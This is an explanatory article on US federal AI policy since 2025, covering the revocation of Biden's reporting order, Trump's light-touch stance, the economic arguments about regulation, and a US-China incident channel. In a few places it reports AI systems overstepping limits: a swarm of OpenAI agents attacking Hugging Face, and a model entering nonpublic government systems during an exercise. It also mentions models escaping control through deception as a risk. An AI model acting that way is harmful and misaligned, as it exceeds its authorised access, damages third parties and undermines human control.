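# US federal policy of avoiding new AI regulation, and its effect on AI safety oversight

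## The policy and how it took shape since January 2025

Presidents have set US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) more than Congress has. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of AI models, and each new president has been free to undo the last one's orders. Since January 2025, the second administration of President Donald Trump has held that new regulation would make the country lose its lead in AI. It has relied instead on voluntary arrangements with AI companies, existing law and case-by-case intervention. The position that AI needs few or no new binding rules beyond existing law is usually called a light-touch policy.

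The policy matters for safety because of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials under both Trump and his predecessor, Joe Biden, have written that these models may help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. Biden's officials also wrote that a model might evade human control. The two administrations differ mainly over what the government should require of the companies that build frontier models.

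### Orders, statutes and rules

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, and the Constitution does not mention them, but lawyers widely accept that the power exists (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. A president can therefore tell the Commerce Department to use an authority it already has or to review its past decisions, but cannot impose a new duty on private companies where no law supplies the authority. Courts can review an order, and a later president can revoke it.

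A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can create new duties, penalties and agencies. It stays in force after the president leaves office, since only another statute can repeal it.

Congress often leaves the details of a statute to an agency, and the agency's rules can bind the public as firmly as the statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule and cites the law that authorizes it, typically takes public comments for at least 30 days, then publishes a final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. A court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority under the statute, violated a constitutional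 right or skipped a required step.

Notice and comment is slow, but it also makes a finished rule hard to remove. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration’s Regulations?*, a new administration generally has to go through the process again to repeal a rule, unless Congress overturns it through a faster special procedure. Biden's main AI safety requirement never became a finished rule.

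### Biden's 2023 order and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its eight guiding principles covered a wide range of subjects, including workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Its most important provision for frontier models was a reporting requirement. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful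 automated hacking; and escaping human control through deception.

These companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs and how they protected them. They also had to report who held their models' weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) and how they guarded those weights against theft. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe what they had done about the findings. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

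Biden set provisional thresholds, which Commerce could change. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, connected by a fast enough network, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

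No statute told Commerce to oversee AI models, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the national defense. The Act also allows the government to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for studies of the country's industrial base. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce reasoned that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government had to know whether capable models would be available, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable them. Commerce said the government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

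The argument is somewhat indirect, and it supported only a duty to inform. The reporting section did not allow the government to delay or forbid a model's release, however alarming the test results.

Commerce collected a first round of answers through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have replaced the survey with quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. The revocation was item (ggg) in a longer order, according to a US Code note reproduced by CustomsMobile. If Commerce had finalized the rule, the new administration would have had to repeal it through a separate process.

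The revocation ended the duty to submit safety test results and halted the rulemaking, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that week. Agencies had already finished much of the work Biden assigned them, and their guidance and reports stayed in place unless someone replaced them. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, also survived. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) credited Biden's order with prompting its creation, but The Conference Board, a business research group, pointed out that the Biden administration had set it up separately on the day of the order. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

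Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told the IAPP that the technology industry had long argued that companies could adopt many principles of AI governance voluntarily. "We are now in the middle of a live experiment," he said, to see whether that was true.

### The January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order placed no duties on AI companies. It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and required them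 to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

Officials were to identify actions that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way, and agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind them. The text is narrower than Klare (2026) suggests in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, which describes it as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

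Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements came out in April 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compared the two sets and found that the new memos kept most of the old structure. Every agency still needed a chief AI officer. If an AI system could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the agency still had to test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and allow for human intervention. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring such systems into line or shut them down. These safety requirements are binding, but they apply to federal agencies as users of AI and impose nothing directly on companies that train frontier models.

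The action plan, "Winning the Race", followed on 23 July 2025. Axios (2025) read it as permission for industry to move as fast as it wanted in the name of global competition, which fairly describes its opening pages. The full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation", where the White House wrote that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The White House objected to Biden's order at least partly because of what might have come next, writing that it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

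Several recommendations put this into practice:

- The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and agencies would work to revise or repeal rules that did so unnecessarily.
- Agencies that hand out AI-related money would consider each state's AI laws, and limit funding where those laws might make the money less effective. The White House added that it should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.
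- Officials would review the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had opened under Biden, and seek to change or set aside past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

In later pages, by contrast, the White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes their behavior hard to predict. It proposed a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), methods for controlling AI systems, and their resistance to deliberate attack. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and federal agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers so that they could do such work well. Other items covered responding to AI failures and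 sharing information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure.

The White House went further on biosecurity. It recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it called for enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan proposed no comparable requirement for AI developers.

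In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) especially welcomed the section on frontier model evaluations but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how the president and the agencies carried it out. The plan is a list of recommendations with even less legal force than an executive order, and its safety items needed staff, money and willing companies.

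### What the policy rules out and what it leaves in

The administration most clearly rejects licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing a model. Trump set up voluntary testing of frontier models in June 2026 through a White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He included a clause under which nothing in the testing section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The clause limits only how officials may read that section. It does not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law, and a later president could drop it.

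The administration also opposes new general rules for AI developers, whether federal or state, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. But Trump did sign the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing sexually explicit deepfakes without the subject's consent.

The government is still involved in AI. It sets conditions on the AI it buys and uses. The action plan called for it to contract only with developers whose language models are "free from top-down ideological bias", and a national security memorandum of 6 June 2026 required rigorous testing of the AI that security agencies use. The government also restricts exports of advanced chips, and the plan proposed tighter controls. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to using existing criminal laws to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. These measures are compatible with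 the light-touch policy because none of them requires a company to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it to the public.

Klare sees the two June 2026 directives as a turn toward caution, and attributes it to misbehavior by advanced models, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Federal involvement did grow, but the stated position on regulation hardly changed. In September 2026, after several AI executives had asked for a slowdown or for time for safety measures to catch up, Trump answered that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). On 29 September, Trump and company leaders signed a voluntary pledge that included internal and external reviews of the technology. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as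 he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". In October, the Washington Examiner reported that he had announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In November, he was still warning against regulation that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

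### Timeline to December 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. |
| 26 January 2024 | The Commerce Department sends AI developers a mandatory survey. |
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce publishes its proposed rule for quarterly reports. |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order. |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs the order on removing barriers to AI leadership. |
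| April 2025 | The Office of Management and Budget replaces two memos on federal use and purchase of AI. |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan. |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models. |
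| 6 June 2026 | Trump issues a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump dismisses calls for AI guardrails. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and AI company leaders sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force. |
| 19 November 2026 | News outlets report Trump's warning against "robust" AI regulation. |

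## The argument against new AI regulation, and the replies

Defenders of the light-touch policy usually argue that the United States must beat China, that rules written now will turn out wrong, that existing law already covers the harms, that regulation favors large companies, and that voluntary arrangements tend to become compulsory. These claims are independent, so someone could doubt that early rules work well and still think competition with China is a poor reason to have no rules. They are also objections to different policies. The worry about large companies applies mainly to expensive requirements such as licensing, while the worry about voluntary arrangements applies even to optional tests.

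### Beating China

Trump told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled the AI talks with China, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump also thinks that winning would itself help address the risks of AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The idea is presumably that the leading country can defend itself against whatever others build.

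A safety rule would let China overtake the United States only if it slowed American developers by more than their lead and China did not slow down too. On 14 September, Trump said the United States was leading every other country "by a lot" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*). A country that far ahead can spend a few weeks on testing before each release and keep its lead. If the lead were only a month or two, the argument against a safety rule would be much stronger.

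Trump has also said that China has no such restrictions, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), but as stated this is wrong. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could sway public opinion. These rules are mostly meant to control content for political reasons, so Trump has a point if he means rules against catastrophic risks. But the Chinese rules are binding, and Chinese developers have remained close competitors while following them.

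Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rejects the argument even assuming the race is close. Boak quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". If an American model escapes its developer's control, the United States suffers the damage whether or not it was ahead.

The government has other ways to protect a lead. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule imposing license requirements on data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to restrict China's access to American-designed chips abroad, Business Standard reported. The administration is therefore willing to use licensing in the AI industry when it sees a threat from China.

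### Rules written too early

The action plan, which warns against early bureaucracy, was signed by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office; Secretary of State Marco Rubio; and David Sacks, who then coordinated AI policy and was informally known as Trump's AI czar. Vice President JD Vance had made the same point in Paris that February, saying excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

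Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has developed the theory behind this argument. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that experiments with new technology should "generally be permitted by default". Society should deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. On this view, nobody knows in advance which uses of a technology will matter, so a regulator who has to approve each one will block some good ones without the public ever learning what they were.

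AI policy has already fallen behind the technology in some cases. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it included no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add one after ChatGPT appeared. Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations also became outdated quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A month later it released a reasoning model built on V3 that rivaled OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and coding. An American company could have built the same models without having to report anything.

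Waiting to regulate also has a drawback, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. When a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A duty to report test results needs less foresight than some other rules because officials do not have to guess which uses of AI will be good. Lawmakers can also choose a better trigger for regulation than computing power. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) lists options from a California policy report: the cost of developing a model, its performance on tests such as finding software vulnerabilities, or its number of commercial users. A trigger based on performance would cover a cheap but dangerous model if the tests are reliable.

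Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology, but makes an exception for serious harm. That exception may be the hardest part of his theory to apply, and by September 2026 the people building frontier models were themselves warning of such harm. Placing the burden there is reasonable when mistakes are reversible, but much less so when one mistake could kill many people.

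### The 1997 precedent

Thierer and other defenders of the policy often cite *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton White House published on 1 July 1997. Its first two principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment. Defenders partly credit the framework for American companies' later dominance of the internet industry.

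It is hard to say how much credit the policy deserves, because the United States also had plentiful venture capital, a large single market and decades of federal research funding. Congress had also already shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted, in 1996.

The framework dealt with taxes, payments, contracts, copyright, privacy and similar matters. Failures in these areas hurt people, but mostly in ways that courts or later laws could repair. Clinton's officials did regulate strong encryption, which they saw as a threat to national security. They required export licenses for it and relaxed most of the controls only in January 2000. The precedent therefore gives little support to exempting from regulation a technology that poses security risks.

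On the other hand, the encryption controls are a good example of what Thierer fears. To be allowed to export their products, companies built deliberately weak encryption into them. Some of that code was still in web servers and browsers in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could use it to break secure connections.

The framework's approach to privacy is probably the closest parallel to current AI policy. The White House preferred self-regulation and said it would reconsider if that failed. Such a plan is sensible only if someone does regulate when it becomes necessary. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported on a random sample of websites that collected personal information. Only 20% had at least partly adopted all four basic practices (notice, choice, access and security), and the commission asked Congress for legislation. Congress had passed a law on children's data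 in 1998, but more than two decades later it still had not passed a general privacy law.

### Whether existing law is enough

On 24 September 2026 Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) read this as suggesting that the legal system would keep AI in check. This argument has considerable merit. Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI, and people injured by a defective product can sue its maker. Thierer makes a similar case, and prefers remedies for actual harms to restrictions based on hypothetical ones.

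In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors in choosing between lawsuits and safety regulation. Two generally favor lawsuits: companies often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and courts cost less to run because they act only when someone has been hurt. The other two favor regulation: a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and it may escape a lawsuit altogether.

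Frontier AI has all four features. Developers understand their models better than officials do. But a company worth $300 billion that caused a $1 trillion loss could pay for at most 30% of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Victims may also be unable to trace a cyberattack or a pathogen to a particular model.

Criminal law is also hard to apply to harm caused by AI models, because prosecutors generally have to prove that a person acted with intent or some other guilty state of mind. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but prosecutors could not charge the models themselves. Existing law may still apply to the company responsible for a model, but usually only after the damage is done. The Justice Department has no general power to require a safety test before a model is released.

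### Large companies and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or regulators meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025, Sacks called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted by Lee and colleagues. When frontier AI companies asked for regulation in September 2026, Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Boak.

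A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's budget. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget and 40% of a $50 million one. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic want extensive testing and verification, which a few well-funded companies can most easily manage.

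Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI. He said his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team switched to an open model from China. Strict rules on releasing open models could leave defenders with fewer options.

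Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them, as Biden's threshold in effect did. But a threshold high enough to spare startups will also miss a cheaply trained model that turns out to be dangerous, as the DeepSeek example shows. Lawmakers therefore have to weigh the burden on startups against the risk of missing such a model.

The capture argument is also mostly about motives. A company may profit from a rule that the public needs anyway, so its support is weak evidence of whether the rule is good. Self-interest does not fully explain the September appeals either. More than 1,000 AI researchers had endorsed a slowdown, according to Romoser and colleagues, and most of them presumably had no market position to protect. Boak reported that stocks slipped at the prospect of a slower AI buildout.

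Companies can also capture policy by getting rules dropped, which should concern anyone who worries about industry writing the rules. On 21 May 2026 the White House called off the signing of a voluntary AI safety order. Lee and colleagues attribute this to objections from Silicon Valley, which Sacks, by then the former AI czar, passed on by phone in the hours before the ceremony.

### From voluntary to mandatory

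The order that the White House abandoned in May would have created a voluntary program for companies to share models with the government up to 90 days before release. The draft expressly excluded penalties, licensing and preclearance. Trump said afterward that it "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China", but it is not obvious how a voluntary program would interfere with that lead.

The objection makes more sense if optional programs tend not to stay optional. In the action plan, Kratsios and Sacks had made a similar objection to Biden's order. Once an agency has staff, test procedures and a list of participants, a later government can easily make the program compulsory. Participating companies may want their rivals to face the same costs. Once most companies have joined, those that refuse start to look suspicious.

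In July 2023, seven AI companies promised President Biden that they would test their models before release and share information about the risks. About fourteen weeks later, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government.

But such a step can easily be undone. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. The objection also delayed voluntary testing only briefly, since Trump signed the June order twelve days after calling off the May signing. A lasting requirement would need legislation from Congress, where opponents would have ample opportunity to fight it.

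Making some voluntary steps mandatory may also be a good thing. Under a purely voluntary system, a company that skips a test has an advantage because it can release its model sooner than a rival that runs the test. Refusing modest measures is risky for people who dislike regulation, because a disaster that those measures could have prevented may lead to stricter laws. Congress tightened drug approval in 1962 after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and tightened corporate accounting rules in 2002 after Enron collapsed.

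### An illustration with numbers

Much of this disagreement fits into one inequality. A rule is worth having if

p × r × H > C

where p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, H is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the rule's yearly cost, including any growth and useful products that it prevents. The numbers below are invented. They only show how two people can reason in the same way and reach opposite conclusions.

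| | Opponent of the rule | Supporter of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p, yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.01% | 1% |
| r, share of the risk removed | 5% | 20% |
| H, loss | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected yearly benefit (p × r × H) | $5 million | $20 billion |
| C, yearly cost | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Worth having? | No | Yes |

The two estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of 4,000 because they differ by a factor of 100 on the chance of catastrophe, 10 on the size of the loss, and 4 on the rule's effectiveness. The rule's benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.05% a year (one in 2,000) using the supporter's other figures, or above 20% a year using the opponent's.

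The arguments about early rules, existing law, capture and voluntary programs mostly concern r and C. A badly designed rule removes little risk and costs a lot. If the threat of lawsuits already makes companies careful, a new rule removes less risk. Capture adds to the cost by reducing competition, and a voluntary program will cost more if it later becomes compulsory. None of these arguments shows that p is small. Trump disputes p directly in a remark quoted by Romoser and colleagues, saying that critics are "bringing up things that won't happen".

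A race with China adds another cost:

p × r × H > C + q × L

Here q is how much the rule raises the yearly chance that China wins the race, and L is the loss if China wins. If L is also $10 trillion, the supporter's rule stops being worthwhile once q is above 0.19%, or about one in 500 a year. A small effect on the race could therefore outweigh a substantial safety benefit.

However, this argument multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss, just as Trump's critics do when they reason about catastrophes. When Bessent says that "nothing else would matter", he is in effect claiming that L is larger than everything else in the calculation. Calling one danger speculative while accepting the other without evidence would be inconsistent. Both p and q are very uncertain, and a rule requiring companies to report test results has some extra value because it helps officials estimate p.

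China also affects r. If half the risk comes from Chinese models, an American rule that would otherwise remove 20% of total risk removes only 10%, and the supporter's benefit falls to $10 billion. If China adopted an equivalent rule, the benefit would recover and q would shrink toward zero. A coordinated slowdown is therefore much easier to defend than a unilateral one.

### The September 2026 dispute

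On 12 September the heads of four leading AI developers backed a coordinated slowdown: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Public alarm had grown that week after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and warned that uncontrolled AI could end the world. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that favor government controls. Coxon said he had acted on his own, Romoser and colleagues reported.

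Amodei explained his position in an essay, citing AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Boak quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or more. Altman agreed that the benefits of slowing down outweighed the drawbacks, and said companies would need the government's help with international coordination. A company that slows down alone falls behind, but it would roughly keep its position if an agreement made every company slow down.

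In his first response, on 13 September, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, according to AsiaOne. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

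The boast reflects a preference for a president's judgment over general rules. A president can respond to a danger that rule-writers did not foresee, but only if he learns about it in time and already has the legal power to act. This safeguard also lasts only while he is in office and paying attention.

China's government did not welcome the proposed slowdown either. On the day of Trump's post, a foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Some in China saw the proposal as an American attempt to keep its lead. This supports Trump's doubts about a joint slowdown, but it also suggests that neither government had seriously tested whether the other was willing.

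Later that month Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", and said China agreed. According to Roytburg, Xi stood beside him hours later and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

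In November Trump sounded more flexible. He told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but that he did not want regulation to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters noted that it was unclear what level of safeguards he had in mind. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

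These statements are less contradictory if "guardrails" means pledges, prosecutions and voluntary tests. Trump did not endorse a specific binding rule in any of them. The policy stayed the same between September and November, although his tone changed.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

While Trump rejected guardrails in public, Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that their governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The two met in New York in the week of the Washington summit. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, had judged that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that Trump and Xi might cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks.

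The summit produced roughly that. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government used "AI".

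The channel is supposed to prevent a mistake that could start a war. An AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation without orders from any government. American and Chinese security experts warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that the targeted country could then have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. A quick message saying that the incident was an accident might help, if that country believed it.

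Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up the centers, which still keep a line open around the clock.

The AI channel is much less developed. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise, and it is unclear whether Washington would have been expected to send a warning if the service had been Chinese.

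The federal government can also warn other governments only about problems it knows of. Since Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, it has relied largely on AI companies to report problems voluntarily. An alert system between governments would work better if companies had to report serious incidents to their own government first.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such testing remained optional in the United States. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). This would go beyond a 2024 understanding between Biden and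 Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these arrangements requires anything of AI developers. In Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the United States and China discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The article appeared on 24 November, and according to its photo caption, the next round of the dialogue was still due that month.

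## What studies show about regulation and innovation

Economists have studied many industries to test whether regulation slows innovation, but AI laws are too new to have produced much direct evidence. The most careful studies concern labor law, data protection and pollution. Their results are mixed, and most of the rules they cover differ a lot from a requirement to test AI models.

### French firms with 49 employees

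In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) measured how regulation affects innovation using French labor law, which becomes stricter once a company has 50 employees. At that size, a company must set up a works council to represent staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. The study matched patent data to tax records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms, all of which had 10 to 100 employees when they entered the data.

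Larger firms are generally more likely to have patents, but the share of firms with patents drops suddenly just below 50 employees. The drop could have causes other than regulation, so the economists also looked at how 20,640 manufacturing firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. On average, a 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1%. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, presumably because growth would have brought them under the stricter rules.

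The economists then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The evidence for an effect near the threshold is strong, but the 5.7% is much less certain. Statistical uncertainty about the size of the tax puts the loss of innovation between 1% (25th percentile) and 10.5% (75th percentile). Changing one assumption about how research spending turns into patents moves the loss between 2.9% and 9.2%.

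The study covers only labor rules, and some of them cost more as company size increases. The loss also appeared only in incremental patents. Firms near the threshold produced as many radical inventions as the model would predict without the rules, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway prefers to do so with a major invention. This is mildly reassuring about frontier AI, where developers are trying to make large advances, but nobody has tested whether the result applies there.

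### Apps and start-ups after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The paper used a model of the app market to estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

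The main problem is that the study has no control group, which the economists acknowledge. GDPR protects EU residents wherever an app's developer is based, so it is hard to find apps it didn't affect. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure was between 37.7% and 50%. GDPR may have caused losses worldwide, but another cause could have produced the same numbers.

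Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that Google's own cleanup of its app store might help explain why the number of apps there fell after GDPR took effect. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it carried out the first large cleanup in the store's ten-year history. Apple had always removed outdated apps. The number of apps in Apple's store fell by about 10% after GDPR took effect, but it had already fallen by about 8% before.

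Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for privacy-sensitive permissions disappeared at almost twice the rate of other apps (29.7% against 15.6% within one quarter). But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so GDPR may not be the cause of the difference. Their evidence on new apps is better, because the number of new apps also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's cleanup cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. GDPR probably did discourage new apps, but Google's cleanup may account for much of the one-third loss of existing apps.

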